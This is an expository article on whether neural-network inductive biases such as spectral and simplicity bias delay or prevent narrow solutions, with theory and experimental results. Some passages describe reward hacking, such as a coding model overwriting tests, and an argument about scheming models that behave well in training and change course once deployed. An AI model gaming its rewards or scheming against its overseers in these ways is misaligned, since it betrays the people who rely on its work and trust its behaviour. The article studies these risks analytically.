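# Whether inductive biases delay narrow solutions or prevent them: evidence from long training

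## What is an inductive bias, and what would it mean for one to delay or prevent a solution?

An inductive bias is a training method's tendency to arrive at some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well. Every method that learns from examples has one, because a finite set of examples never determines the correct output for a new case. In neural networks, the best-documented biases are towards smooth, simple and common patterns. It is less clear whether networks trained for a very long time eventually learn sharp, complicated or rare patterns, or never do.

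Training a network means reducing its *loss*, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones on the training examples. Gradient descent does this in small steps. Each step computes which direction to change each of the network's adjustable numbers, called *weights*, to reduce the loss, then moves all the weights slightly that way. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual version, estimates the direction from a small random batch of examples. Modern networks are often *overparameterised*, meaning they have more weights than they need to fit the training set, so many settings of the weights bring the loss close to zero.

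Those settings can give very different outputs outside the training set. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, consider a network that learns four-digit addition from 992 worked problems. There are 100 million possible pairs of inputs and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of input-output tables that agree with all 992 problems is about 430 million digits long. Almost all of those tables are nonsense on the remaining problems, yet trained networks do generalise to them. Networks are also able to represent solutions that generalise badly. Belrose and Pope cite an experiment by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who added a term to the loss that rewarded failure on held-out examples. The resulting networks had near-perfect training accuracy but test accuracy below 53%, where guessing gives 50%. Ordinary SGD on the same problem reached 98.5%, and the bad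 networks were close to the good one in weight space.

The bias in this case is a preference that rules nothing out. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, calls this a soft inductive bias and contrasts it with a restriction bias, which excludes some solutions entirely. His example is a high-order polynomial $f(x) = \sum_j w_j x^j$, which an optimiser fits by minimising the data error plus a penalty $\sum_j \gamma^j w_j^2$ with $\gamma > 1$. The penalty weights high-order coefficients more heavily, so the fit uses those terms only as far as they are needed to fit the data. A restriction bias would instead limit the polynomial to order two.

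A soft bias can prevent a solution as well as delay it, as the polynomial example shows. If the data lie on a straight line, the best penalised fit is that line, and running the optimiser for another million steps does not change it. Cubic solutions are still available, but the fit would become cubic only if new data curved.

This literature often discusses two biases. *Spectral bias* is the tendency to fit slowly varying (low-frequency) parts of a target function before rapidly varying (high-frequency) ones. A network trained on a year of hourly temperatures will learn the change from winter to summer well before the change from night to day. *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues, 2018) introduced the term, and *Spectral Bias in Practice* (Fridovich-Keil, 2021) measured the same tendency in modern image classifiers. *Simplicity bias* is the tendency to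 rely on the simplest feature that predicts the answer. A classifier that could sort ripe tomatoes from unripe ones by colour or skin texture will use colour. In the extreme cases that *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) documents, networks ignore every other feature.

People use "simple" to mean both smooth and short to describe, as John Maxwell pointed out in a comment on *Inductive biases stick around* (evhub, 2019), a post by the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger. A function can have one property without the other. A tall square wave, for example, takes one line to describe but is not smooth.

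### Where the bias sits

An inductive bias can come from the architecture, through the way a network's weights translate into a function, or from training, through the order in which the network learns things under gradient descent. Spectral bias, as Rahaman and colleagues define it, concerns the order of learning. To isolate the architecture's contribution, one has to study networks without gradient descent.

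Teney, Nicolicioiu and colleagues did this in *Neural Redshift* by studying untrained networks. They drew the weights at random, evaluated each network on a regular grid of inputs, and measured the complexity of the function it computed in three ways: the average frequency in its Fourier decomposition, the average order in a polynomial decomposition, and how well a standard compression algorithm could shrink the list of outputs. The measures agreed closely. With ReLU units (the common choice, which passes positive values through and sets negative ones to zero), virtually every random network computed a simple function, regardless of its depth or the size of its weights. With tanh, sine or Gaussian units, complexity rose steeply with depth and weight size. Width made no difference. Residual connections, which let a layer's input bypass the layer, lowered complexity, and gating, which multiplies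 internal signals together, raised it. An untrained GPT-2, a small language model, showed the same pattern. Its output sequences were fairly compressible, and how compressible they were depended on the activation function.

The simplicity bias therefore comes from particular components and can be removed by changing them, though removing it does not always help. Teney and colleagues also built a network with no preference among frequencies, and it was practically useless.

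The bias at random weights also carried over into trained networks. Teney and colleagues trained various architectures to say whether the sum of several integers, taken modulo $M$, falls in the lower half of the range. The answer changes more often as the sum grows when $M$ is smaller. Of three versions of the task, ReLU networks solved only the one with the largest $M$. On the others they could reach perfect training accuracy and still fail on new inputs, while some networks with other activations, suitably scaled, solved all three. In another test, the team started gradient descent from weights that already implemented a complex function, and an architecture biased towards simplicity still did not end at a complex solution. However, the team also notes that complex functions only need precisely adjusted weights, which random sampling will rarely hit but gradient descent can find. Most of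 these networks were small, and the team does not claim to have replaced the earlier work on gradient descent.

Researchers still dispute how much of a network's ability to generalise comes from the optimiser and how much from the architecture. The *volume hypothesis* holds that, among all weight settings that fit the data, those that generalise well occupy most of the volume, so SGD would find one without any special bias towards them. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, compared random networks that happened to fit a small training set with networks that SGD had fitted, and found that the benefit of extra width came from SGD, while the harm from extra depth came from the architecture. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, suspected that the size of the training set mattered. They estimated the volumes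 for networks with binary weights on 30, 300 and 600 training images, and found that SGD's advantage over random sampling generally shrank as the data grew. The newest theoretical support for the role of architecture is a proof by Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*. They consider a ReLU network of width $W$ and depth $D$, drawn uniformly from all those that fit $n$ examples. If some small network of width $w$ and depth $d$ explains the data, the large random network's error rate on new inputs is at most of order $wdWD/n$, up to logarithmic factors, because the large architecture contains an enormous number of near-copies of the small network. Nobody could run this sampler in practice, and networks with binary weights are very different from production models, but the results are consistent with generalisation depending heavily on the optimiser when data is scarce and more on the architecture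 as data grows.

Whether an inductive bias fades over long training depends on where it lies. If it affects the order in which a model learns solutions, it fades as training continues, because the model eventually learns the later ones too. A bias in the architecture does not change during training, and whether it keeps preventing a solution depends on whether the gradient pushes the model toward that solution despite the bias.

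### Three senses of "narrow"

A narrow solution, in the debates that follow, can be any of three things, and writers slide between them.

It can be *high-frequency*, meaning that small changes in the input change the output sharply, as in the modular sums above. It can be *rare in the training data*, like an irregular verb that appears twice in a corpus. Or it can be *rarely produced by the starting policy*, which applies only in reinforcement learning, where the model generates its own training material. The *baseline rate* is the share of attempts that show the behaviour before reinforcement learning begins.

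How rapidly a function's output varies with its input is independent of how often training produces examples of that function. In a dataset made up entirely of modular sums, every example contains the high-frequency pattern. The rule "put the word *silver* in every answer" could hardly be smoother as a function of the prompt, since it does the same thing everywhere, yet a model asked about the benefits of exercise will almost never follow it unprompted. A proof that high frequencies take long to learn is therefore no evidence about the *silver* rule, and a demonstration that reinforcement learning found that rule would not show that gradient descent eventually finds high-frequency functions.

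### Delay, prevention and out of reach

*Delay* means that the same procedure reaches the solution after a finite amount of further training. *Prevention* means that the procedure never reaches it, however long it runs. An intermediate case is *out of reach within budget*, where the procedure would eventually reach the solution, but only after more training than anyone could run. A failed run of fixed length is, by itself, consistent with all three. This applies to the ReLU networks that had failed on fast modular sums by the end of their training.

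Two tests can help distinguish a bias that delays a solution from one that prevents it. The first is whether the training time needed is finite. Suppose the error on some component of the target shrinks in proportion to $e^{-\lambda t}$. For any positive $\lambda$, the time to reach a given accuracy is finite, though a small enough $\lambda$ makes it too long for any practical training run. At $\lambda = 0$, the time is infinite. *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies* (2019) gives an example of the zero case. It shows that two-layer networks without constant offsets (also called biases, in a different sense) cannot represent functions with odd frequencies, so no amount of training produces them. Otherwise, in the same analysis, the network fits low frequencies first and gradually adds higher ones.

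The other test is whether a training signal towards the solution remains once the network has learned a simpler one. For squared error, the gradient is proportional to $\sum_i (f(x_i) - y_i)\,\nabla f(x_i)$, where $f(x_i)$ is the network's output on example $i$, $y_i$ is the correct answer and $\nabla$ is the derivative with respect to the weights. Each example's contribution is therefore proportional to its remaining error. In the temperature example, a network that has fitted the seasons still makes day-night errors, and these continue to change its weights. But Teney and colleagues also trained networks on images in which a handwritten digit and a band of colour both predicted the label. A network that predicts every label perfectly from the colour has no remaining error to push it towards using the digit, so it may never learn to recognise digits, even though it may be well able to.

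In practice, the log loss common in classification approaches zero without reaching it, so a faint training signal persists, and penalties on large weights keep affecting the weights after the network has fitted the data. More training also does not necessarily counteract the bias. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (Tsoy and Konstantinov, 2024) shows that for one family of datasets, the simplicity bias intensifies in the later stages of training.

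### Signals from data and signals from sampling

Reinforcement learning trains a model using scores instead of the list of right answers used in supervised learning, the setting so far. The *policy* is the model seen as a rule that assigns probabilities to actions or answers, a *rollout* is one sampled attempt at a task, and the *reward* is the number that a scoring procedure gives the rollout. Training makes the behaviour in higher-scoring rollouts more likely. An *exploit*, or reward hack, is behaviour that earns high measured reward without doing the intended task, such as a coding model overwriting the tests instead of repairing the program. NIST, the US standards institute, describes it as convergence on unintended solutions that provide a high reward. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* includes several cases in which models found an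 exploit by chance, were rewarded for it and then used it more often.

Supervised learning and reinforcement learning differ mainly in the chance step. A supervised dataset keeps presenting the target however far the network is from it, while reinforcement learning gives a signal only for behaviour that the policy happens to sample.

A toy case shows how much this matters. Suppose a policy chooses a certain answer with probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, where $\theta$ is a single weight. If supervised data label that answer as correct, gradient descent on the log loss moves $\theta$ at a rate of $1-p$, which is close to 1 when $p$ is tiny. If instead the answer earns a reward of 1 and all others earn 0, gradient ascent on the expected reward moves $\theta$ at a rate of $p(1-p)$, which is close to 0. Starting from $p = 10^{-6}$, the supervised learner reaches $p = 1/2$ after about 15 units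 of training time, and the reinforcement learner after about a million. For a small starting probability $p_0$, these times grow roughly as $\ln(1/p_0)$ and $1/p_0$.

Both are finite, so by the first test both are delays. But the smooth formula makes reinforcement learning look more effective than it is, because a real run draws a limited number of rollouts, and the signal is exactly zero until one of them contains the behaviour. The formula also leaves out that practical algorithms rescale rewards, which reduces how much rarity slows learning, and that training on other things can move $p$ up or down. A language model gives nearly every string of text some positive probability, so a baseline rate of exactly zero is unusual, but rates so low that no practical budget would produce a single instance are common.

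The second test also has a counterpart. Many algorithms score each rollout against the others in its group, so if all of them earn the same reward, none is reinforced. If a policy already gets full marks honestly on every attempt, training does not push it towards an exploit that would also get full marks. An exploit that scores higher than the honest solution can be reinforced if the policy samples it.

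### Two positions

One view comes from people who run reinforcement learning and see exploits emerge. In the words of Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), rare hacks "aren't impossible, just slow", because any behavior that has a nonzero probability and earns reward will become more common.

Others hold that biases determine which solutions training ever reaches. Hubinger argued in 2019 against the idea that bigger models and more data would make inductive biases negligible. Once a network fits its training data perfectly, he reasoned, any further gain in performance from making it larger must come from the bias. Belrose and Pope apply a similar thought to *scheming*, in which a model behaves well in training so that it can pursue other aims later. They argue that a schemer must compute a high-frequency function, because its behaviour has to change dramatically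 in response to subtle cues that it has left the test environment, and that networks are biased towards low-frequency functions.

These writers agree that biases matter but make different forecasts. Hubinger expected the bias to favour models that run an internal search to pursue a goal of their own, since such models are compact to describe. Maxwell objected that if SGD's bias is really towards smoothness, compactness gives no reason to expect them. The argument from frequency also has a gap, because nobody knows how to compute the frequency of a behaviour like deception. Pope himself wrote, in a roundup of papers on inductive biases, that ranking mathematical functions by frequency is easy, but ranking them by how far they incline a network towards liking geese is not. In one paper from the roundup, changing the activation function removed the spectral bias, and the networks still worked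 well on some tasks.

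## How much longer do high-frequency and rare patterns take to learn?

For very wide networks, theory gives a formula for how long each part of a target function takes to learn. The delay is finite for almost every pattern, but it can grow so steeply that the difference between delaying a pattern and preventing it stops mattering in practice. The delay also depends a good deal on the training method.

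### Where the delay comes from

Let $f(x;\theta)$ be the output of a network with weights $\theta$ on input $x$, and suppose gradient descent is reducing the squared error on $n$ training examples. In a very wide network, tiny changes to many weights add up to a large change in the output. The weights therefore stay near their starting values $\theta_0$, and a linear approximation works well:

$$f(x;\theta) \approx f(x;\theta_0) + \nabla f(x;\theta_0)\cdot(\theta-\theta_0).$$

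Researchers call this the *lazy* regime. The function can still be a complicated curve in $x$, but it is linear in the weights.

Now collect the $n$ errors at step $t$ in a vector $e_t$, and let $J$ be the matrix whose rows are the gradients $\nabla f(x_i;\theta_0)$. A gradient step of size $\eta$ changes the weights by $-\eta J^{\top} e_t$, which changes the outputs by $-\eta JJ^{\top} e_t$. So the errors follow

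$$e_{t+1} = (I-\eta K)\,e_t, \qquad K = JJ^{\top}.$$

The matrix $K$ is the *neural tangent kernel*. Its entry $K_{ij}$ measures how much a step that corrects example $j$ also moves the output on example $i$. An eigenvector $v_i$ of $K$ is a pattern of errors across the training set that keeps its shape as it shrinks. If its eigenvalue is $\lambda_i$, each step multiplies that part of the error by $1-\eta\lambda_i$. After $t$ steps the remaining fraction is about $e^{-\eta\lambda_i t}$, and getting it down to a fraction $\varepsilon$ takes

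$$t \approx \frac{\ln(1/\varepsilon)}{\eta\lambda_i}.$$

This time is finite for every positive eigenvalue. A larger step size does not close the gap between components, because the error along the largest eigenvalue starts to grow once $\eta\lambda$ exceeds 2. With the step size limited in this way, the slowest component determines how long the run has to be.

### How the delay grows with frequency

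*The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies*, by Ronen Basri and colleagues, derives the eigenvalues for a two-layer ReLU network whose inputs are spread evenly around a circle. The eigenvectors are sines and cosines, and the eigenvalue at frequency $k$ shrinks as $1/k^2$. If the proportion is exact and the network needs 100 steps to learn frequency 1, it needs 10,000 steps for frequency 10 and a million for frequency 100. Reducing the remaining error from 5% to 0.25% only doubles each figure.

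To test the prediction, Basri and colleagues trained networks on one frequency $k$ at a time and counted the epochs (passes through the data) until 5% of the error remained. They then estimated what power of $k$ the count grew in proportion to.

| Network | Data on a circle | Data on a sphere |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted exponent | 2 | 3 |
| Two layers, no constant offsets (even frequencies) | 2.15 | 2.74 |
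| Two layers with offsets | 1.94 | 2.87 |
| Five hidden layers | 1.94 | not reported |
| Ten hidden layers, residual | 2.11 | 3.13 |

The agreement is closer than the theory guarantees. The proof behind the formula requires the number of units to grow with the seventh power of the number of examples, but the two-layer networks in the circle tests had 4,000 units for 1,001 examples. However, the tests were very small by modern standards, and Basri and colleagues leave open how far lazy-regime results apply to large systems.

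For data on higher-dimensional spheres, they estimate numerically that the time grows roughly as $k^d$, where $d$ tracks the dimension of the data. With $d=10$, frequency 10 would take ten billion times as long as frequency 1. The network would still learn the pattern eventually, but not within any practical training run. The relevant dimension depends on more than the number of input values. In the deep-network tests, the circle sat at a random angle in a 30-dimensional space, and the exponent stayed near 2. Rahaman and colleagues also found that high frequencies become easier to learn when the data lie on a low-dimensional surface with a complicated shape. The learning time for photographs therefore can't be estimated by using the number of pixels as the exponent.

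Even in simple cases, the power law predicts learning time only roughly. In one demonstration by Basri and colleagues, a network trained on the sum of two waves, of frequency 4 and 14, learned the lower-frequency wave after 50 epochs and the whole function only after about 22,000. If learning time grew with the square of frequency, the second wave would have taken about 12 times as long as the first, but it took about 440 times as long.

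The two-layer network without constant offsets, the earlier example of prevention, has an eigenvalue of exactly zero for every odd frequency from 3 upwards. A ReLU unit without an offset is the sum of a straight line, $z/2$, and an even function, $|z|/2$, so adding up such units can produce only frequency 1 and the even frequencies. A combination of even frequencies can still pass through a finite set of points that lie on an odd wave. Basri and colleagues fitted 51 points from $\cos(3\theta)$ exactly this way, by fixing the first layer and optimising the second, but the network swung wildly between the points. Adding offsets removes the obstacle, and the network then learns odd frequencies about as fast as even ones.

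### What networks did in practice

The experiments that established spectral bias predate the exact rates. Rahaman and colleagues trained a six-layer ReLU network on a sum of ten sine waves with frequencies from 5 to 50. In one version all the waves had the same height, and in another the height rose with frequency from 0.1 to 1, so the faster waves accounted for most of the error. Both times, the network fitted the waves in order from slowest to fastest. This fits the formula, in which learning time depends only logarithmically on the initial size of the error but is inversely proportional to the eigenvalue.

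Rahaman and colleagues also suggest a mechanism that does not depend on the lazy regime. The size of a network's weights limits how strongly it can express high frequencies, and gradient descent enlarges the weights only gradually. In their experiments, the weights grew as the network learned higher frequencies. When they randomly perturbed the trained weights, the high frequencies degraded first, which suggests that high frequencies need finely adjusted weights.

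The same team added noise, in the form of a high-frequency wave, to the true labels for images of handwritten digits. The network matched the true labels after about 200 iterations, but its error on them then rose again as it fit the wave, which was the narrow pattern in this experiment.

Fridovich-Keil applied this method to CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. The experimenters made the labels less certain by an amount that oscillated with the overall size of the image's pixel values, and they varied the frequency of that oscillation from 0 to 0.1. Networks learned the slowest oscillations almost at once but did not learn the fastest ones within the 250 epochs of training.

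The failure at 250 epochs is only weak evidence of prevention, because a delay would also produce it. One of the networks began to fit a wave of frequency 0.04 at around epoch 150. If the time grew only as the square of the frequency, a wave of frequency 0.1 would need about 940 epochs. This extrapolation from circles to photographs is crude, but faster growth would only raise the estimate. Fridovich-Keil also found that wider networks fit a given wave more readily, which would be odd if networks could not learn that frequency at all.

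The experiment scored success as the loss against the true labels minus the loss against the altered ones, both measured on validation images, which the network had not trained on. A network that learned the classes but ignored the wave matches the true labels better than the altered ones, so its score is negative. A network that memorised the altered training labels one by one, without recovering the wave, could also get a negative score. The result therefore does not show whether the networks failed to fit the training labels or fitted them in a way that did not generalise to the validation images.

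Neural networks can memorise labels one by one. In *Principal Components Bias in Over-parameterized Linear Models*, Hacohen and Weinshall (2022) recount a 2017 result by Zhang and colleagues that networks can learn any assignment of labels to training examples, including a random one. It is hard to think of a narrower target, since no rule connects one randomly labelled example to the next. Random labels also contain high frequencies as strongly as low ones, so the networks could not have learned them if gradient descent were unable to produce high-frequency functions.

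Networks take longer to learn random labels than true ones. Hacohen and Weinshall trace part of the difference to the inputs. They prove that deep linear networks, which have several layers but no nonlinear units, learn exponentially faster along the directions in which the data vary most. In natural images, those directions tend to correlate with the true classes but not with random labels, so networks learn the true labels faster. Basri and colleagues replaced half the labels of a digit dataset with random ones. Accuracy on clean test images first rose, then fell as the network memorised the wrong labels, so stopping early would have made its bias towards the true labels look permanent.

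When labels are random, images outside the training set have no correct label, so these experiments cannot show that a network would find a sharp rule that generalises. They do rule out the strong claim that the bias keeps networks from fitting irregular data.

### Changing the method changes the delay

The delay is a ratio of eigenvalues, so it can change with the activation function, the nonlinear operation in each unit. *On the Activation Function Dependence of the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (Hong, Siegel and colleagues, 2022) analyses a network with $n$ units and a one-dimensional input, training only the output weights. With ReLU units, the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue grows as $n^4$, so a network with 100 units would learn its slowest component about a hundred million times more slowly than its fastest. With the "Hat" function, which rises from 0 to 1, falls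 back to 0 and is flat elsewhere, the ratio stays bounded for any number of units, provided the hats shrink as units are added.

This is because a ReLU unit changes the output everywhere beyond the point where it switches on. Making a narrow bump therefore requires several ReLU units to cancel one another almost exactly, while a single Hat unit already has that shape.

Hong and colleagues then trained networks with 8,000 units on the sum $\sin x + \sin 3x + \sin 5x$. The ReLU and tanh networks learned the three waves in order of frequency, but the Hat network did not. The comparison with tanh is not fully controlled, because the Hat network's starting weights had a spread of 0.8, against 0.1 for the others. *On understanding and overcoming spectral biases of deep neural network learning methods* (Xu, Zhang and Cai, 2025) shows that, for a tanh unit with input weight $w$, the contribution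 of frequency $k$ to the gradient scales roughly as $e^{-\pi k/(2|w|)}$, so larger weights weaken the bias toward low frequencies. The difference in starting weights matters much less for the comparison with ReLU, since multiplying a ReLU unit's input by a constant only multiplies its output.

The $n^4$ result is compatible with the finding that wider networks fit high frequencies more readily. In the theory, extra units let the network represent finer detail, and that new detail is slow to learn. The CIFAR-10 experiments held the frequency fixed and measured how well networks of different widths fitted it.

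A change of optimiser can shorten the delay without touching the network. *Preconditioning* multiplies the gradient by a matrix before each step, so that directions in which the loss changes slowly get larger steps. Jiang, Voronin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Convergence Behavior of Preconditioned Gradient Descent*, work out the effect of one such method, Levenberg-Marquardt, in the lazy regime. In place of $\lambda_i$, each component shrinks at the rate

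$$\frac{\lambda_i}{\mu+\lambda_i},$$

where $\mu$ is a damping constant that the user sets. Take $\lambda = 1/k^2$ and $\mu = 0.0001$. Under plain gradient descent, frequency 100 is 10,000 times slower than frequency 1. With the preconditioner the rates are 0.9999 and 0.5, so it is only twice as slow.

Setting $\mu$ to zero gives the Gauss-Newton method, which makes all the rates equal but has to invert a matrix that may be close to singular. In practice, the method ignores eigenvalues below some cutoff, and Jiang and colleagues point out that the corresponding components do not converge. With $\lambda = 1/k^2$ and a cutoff of 0.00001, it would learn every frequency up to 316 at the same rate and never learn any higher ones. Plain gradient descent would eventually learn those higher frequencies, so the cutoff prevents learning that would otherwise only be delayed.

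Jiang and colleagues confirmed the predicted rates on a small two-layer network learning a sum of three waves. With Gauss-Newton, the errors at the ten lowest frequencies fell at nearly the same exponential rate. But preconditioning lost much of its effect once the network left the lazy regime, when its weights had moved too far from their starting values for the linear approximation to hold.

Reducing every component of the training error quickly evidently does not guarantee a good solution. A small transformer (the type of network behind current language models) trained on modular addition with a version of Gauss-Newton began to generalise sooner, but its accuracy on unseen problems stalled at 45%, while Adam, the usual optimiser for such models, reached 100%. On handwritten digits, the preconditioned networks also ended up with lower test accuracy. In both cases, switching to a standard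 optimiser partway through training restored the accuracy.

People who solve physical equations with neural networks have the strongest practical reason to reduce spectral bias, because turbulence and light waves involve many frequencies at once. The review by Xu and colleagues groups the remedies into shifting frequencies, rescaling them, combining networks with conventional solvers, and using models that work at several scales. For example, if a wave completes ten cycles in one unit of length, rescaling can stretch it over ten units so that it completes one cycle per unit.

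Another remedy is to include derivatives in the loss. The derivative of $\sin(kx)$ is $k\cos(kx)$, so this gives more weight to high frequencies. Physics-informed neural networks get some of this effect because they train on how badly their output violates a differential equation. According to Xu and colleagues, higher derivatives speed up the learning of high frequencies but can make training unstable. The Deep Ritz method, which uses lower-order derivatives, is more stable but learns fine detail more slowly. Most of these formulations still learn low frequencies first.

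Classical iterative solvers such as the Jacobi method have the opposite bias, removing high-frequency errors faster than low-frequency ones. Learning low frequencies first is therefore a property of particular networks under particular training methods. However, Xu and colleagues report that it also appears under quasi-Newton methods, which use an estimate of the loss's curvature, so using curvature information does not automatically remove it.

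### Patterns that are rare in the data

The kernel depends on the training examples as well as the network, so how often a pattern occurs also affects how fast the network learns it. Fridovich-Keil cites a follow-up by Basri's group, which found that networks learn faster in regions where the examples are denser. Language is an extreme case of uneven density. Under Zipf's law, a common approximation, the frequency of the $k$th most common word is proportional to $1/k$, so a few words occur very often and the many rare ones together make up much of the text.

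Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, start from a stripped-down calculation. Give each class of example its own weight $w_k$, whose ideal value is zero, and let the total loss be $\sum_k \pi_k w_k^2/2$, where $\pi_k$ is the share of the data that belongs to class $k$. Gradient descent with step size $\alpha$ then gives

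$$w_k^{(t)} = (1-\alpha\pi_k)^t\, w_k^{(0)}.$$

This is the earlier formula with class frequency in place of the eigenvalue. The most common class again limits the step size. If word frequencies follow Zipf's law and the steps are small, the 10,000th most common word takes about 10,000 times as long to learn as the most common one.

The log loss that language models use makes the delay worse. For a simple classifier in which every class has its own input, Kunstner and colleagues prove that the loss on class $k$ falls in proportion to $1/(\pi_k t)$, where $\pi_k$ is the class's share of the data and $t$ is training time. A word that makes up a tenth of the data reaches a loss of 0.01 at a time of around 1,000, and one that makes up one part in 100,000 reaches it at around ten million. Cutting the loss by a further factor of ten takes ten times as long, whereas with exponential decay it would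 take a fixed amount of extra time. Since $\pi_k t$ is the class's total weight in training so far, a rare word in this model needs about as much exposure as a common one but takes longer to accumulate it.

The proof also covers *sign descent*, which moves every weight by the same amount and uses only the sign of each weight's gradient to choose the direction. Under sign descent, the loss falls exponentially at a rate that does not depend on $\pi_k$. Sign descent is a simplified version of Adam, which divides each weight's step by the typical size of its recent gradients. Rare words produce small gradients, and this division largely compensates for that.

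Kunstner and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 on Wikipedia articles and tracked the loss separately for common and rare words. SGD made little or no progress on the rarest words, while Adam made progress on all of them. They then built an imbalanced dataset of handwritten digits to check that rarity, rather than something specific to language, was responsible. Half of the images came from the ten ordinary classes, with about 5,000 images each. The other half came from roughly 10,000 new classes with five images each, made by adding a barcode to the corner of existing images. Gradient descent made almost no progress on the rare classes, while Adam learned both halves.

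Adam's success shows that the network had enough capacity to fit the rare classes and that the data contained enough information to do so, so gradient descent was only slow to learn them. Giving the rare classes more weight in the loss also improved gradient descent's performance, as expected if small gradients were the cause. The effect appeared even when every step used the full dataset, so it does not come from small random batches leaving out rare examples.

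Rarity does not always slow gradient descent. Kunstner and colleagues note that if all examples are unrelated, the network has to memorise each one separately. Having more examples then doesn't help a class, and gradient descent fits every class at the same speed. When rare classes do lag, it is because the many examples of a common class reinforce each other.

*Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) extends the comparison to Muon, a newer optimiser that evens out each update across the directions of a weight matrix. The paper treats parts of a language model as associative memories, which store links such as a country and its capital, and reports that Muon learns the rarest links better than Adam does. If so, rare patterns are still at a disadvantage under Adam, and the size of that disadvantage depends on the optimiser.

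These results all concern delay. The proofs give a finite learning time for any class that makes up a positive share of the data. They omit two factors that could instead create a threshold below which a model never learns a fact, however long it trains.

Forgetting could prevent a model from ever reliably learning a rare fact. Language models usually train on small batches, so thousands of steps on other text may pass between two appearances of the fact, and those steps can overwrite it. Full-batch training, which Kunstner and colleagues used for their smaller models, avoids this interval by presenting every example at every step. As a toy calculation, suppose each appearance of a fact closes 20% of the gap between the model's current memory of it and a perfect memory, and training on other text erases 10% of the memory every 1,000 steps. A fact that appears every 1,000 steps settles at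 64% strength just before each new appearance, while one that appears every 10,000 steps settles at about 10%. If the model needs a strength of 50% to answer correctly, it will never do so reliably for a fact that appears less often than about once every 1,700 steps.

Running this procedure for longer does not help, because learning and forgetting now balance. Showing the fact more often would help. A smaller step size would also help if it reduced forgetting more than it reduced learning.

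Limited capacity can also prevent a model from learning rare patterns. Suppose a model can store 1,000 facts, the data contain 10,000, and each takes up the same amount of room. The model then achieves the lowest average loss by storing the 1,000 most common facts, and even perfect optimisation leaves out a fact that is slightly rarer. A larger model could store that fact, as could the same model if the fact were repeated often enough in the data. A penalty on large weights can have a similar effect in a model with room to spare, if fitting a rare example reduces the loss by less than the required weights increase the penalty.

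## When does a network go on ignoring a complex pattern however long it trains?

In most of the examples so far, the network had to learn the slow pattern to remove its remaining error. But a complex pattern can also be redundant, like the digit in the images whose colour band already gave the label. Networks sometimes ignore a redundant pattern completely, even when they learn it easily on its own. Whether more training changes this depends on the loss function, any weight penalty, and how often the simple feature fails.

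### One simple feature against many complex ones

The best-known evidence comes from *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, by Harshay Shah and colleagues. They built datasets in which each input is a list of 50 numbers, and each number is a feature that predicts the label. The simplest feature is positive for one class and negative for the other, so a single threshold separates them. In a *k-slab* feature, the classes alternate in $k$ bands along the number line, so a classifier needs $k-1$ thresholds. The bands of a five-slab feature might run A, B, A, B, A. A feature is more complex if a classifier needs more linear pieces to predict the label as accurately as the feature allows.

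Shah and colleagues trained networks on a dataset with one simple linear feature and 49 complex five-slab features, each of which predicted the label perfectly. To find out which features a trained network used, they shuffled a feature's values among the test examples, which breaks its link to the label. If accuracy falls to chance, the network depends on that feature, and if nothing changes, the network ignores it. Shuffling the linear feature reduced every network's accuracy to chance. Shuffling all the slab features at once had no effect, even on the networks' confidence. The result was the same with one linear feature and 249 complex ones.

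The networks could learn the slabs. When the team removed the linear feature, the same kinds of network reached 100% accuracy on the same number of examples. In another dataset, where the alternatives were seven-slab features, the networks relied entirely on a five-slab feature. So networks can ignore or rely entirely on the same feature, depending on what else predicts the label.

Shah and colleagues found the same behaviour with images. They stacked a handwritten digit on top of a photograph, always pairing a zero with an automobile and a one with a truck. Four standard image classifiers reached 100% accuracy using only the digit. Shuffling the photographs did not change their accuracy, although one of them, GoogLeNet, could reach 95.4% when trained on the photographs alone. The team also searched for a single small change to the pixels that would flip another classifier's predictions on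 many images, and the change they found was concentrated almost entirely in the digit.

They also proved a version of the result for a network with one hidden layer, trained on data with a linear feature and a three-slab feature. After a bounded number of training steps, the weights on the linear feature are far larger than those on the slab feature, which have barely moved from their starting values. Because the number of steps is bounded, the theorem alone cannot rule out that the network learns the slab feature later. However, the theorem uses the *hinge loss*, which is exactly zero on any example that the network gets right by a fixed margin. If the linear feature provided that margin on every example, the network would stop learning altogether.

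A noisy version of the experiment is more informative because the simple feature alone leaves some errors. Shah and colleagues replaced the linear feature's value in a tenth of the examples with a random number near zero that carried no information about the label. A classifier that uses only this feature has to guess on those examples, so it can reach at most about 95% accuracy. The seven-slab features in the same data still predicted the label perfectly. Across six network sizes, training accuracy ranged from 98.4% to 99.9%, but test accuracy was only 94.0% to 94.9%. As before, shuffling the linear feature reduced the networks to guessing.

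The linear feature cannot account for the last three to five percentage points of training accuracy. The networks appear to have memorised most of the exceptions one by one, which does not help with new examples. They therefore reached one kind of narrow solution, an irregular function that fits individual points, but not another, the sharply alternating slab rule that holds for all the data. The remaining error changed the networks without leading them to the slab rule. This may be because only the exceptions still produced much error, so the networks were in effect learning the slabs from a tenth of the data.

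For the noisy experiment, Shah and colleagues searched over learning rates, batch sizes, momentum and weight penalties, but not training length, and kept the networks that did best on validation data. They write that their results do not necessarily imply that SGD and its variants cannot overcome the bias. In their other tests, neither ensembles of networks nor adversarial training, which uses inputs altered to cause mistakes, led the networks to use the complex features.

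### How a learned feature starves the others

*Gradient starvation* is a likely explanation. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term to describe how frequent features slow the learning of less frequent ones, so it originally referred to a delay. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues apply it in *Gradient Starvation* (2020) to features that a network fails to discover at all.

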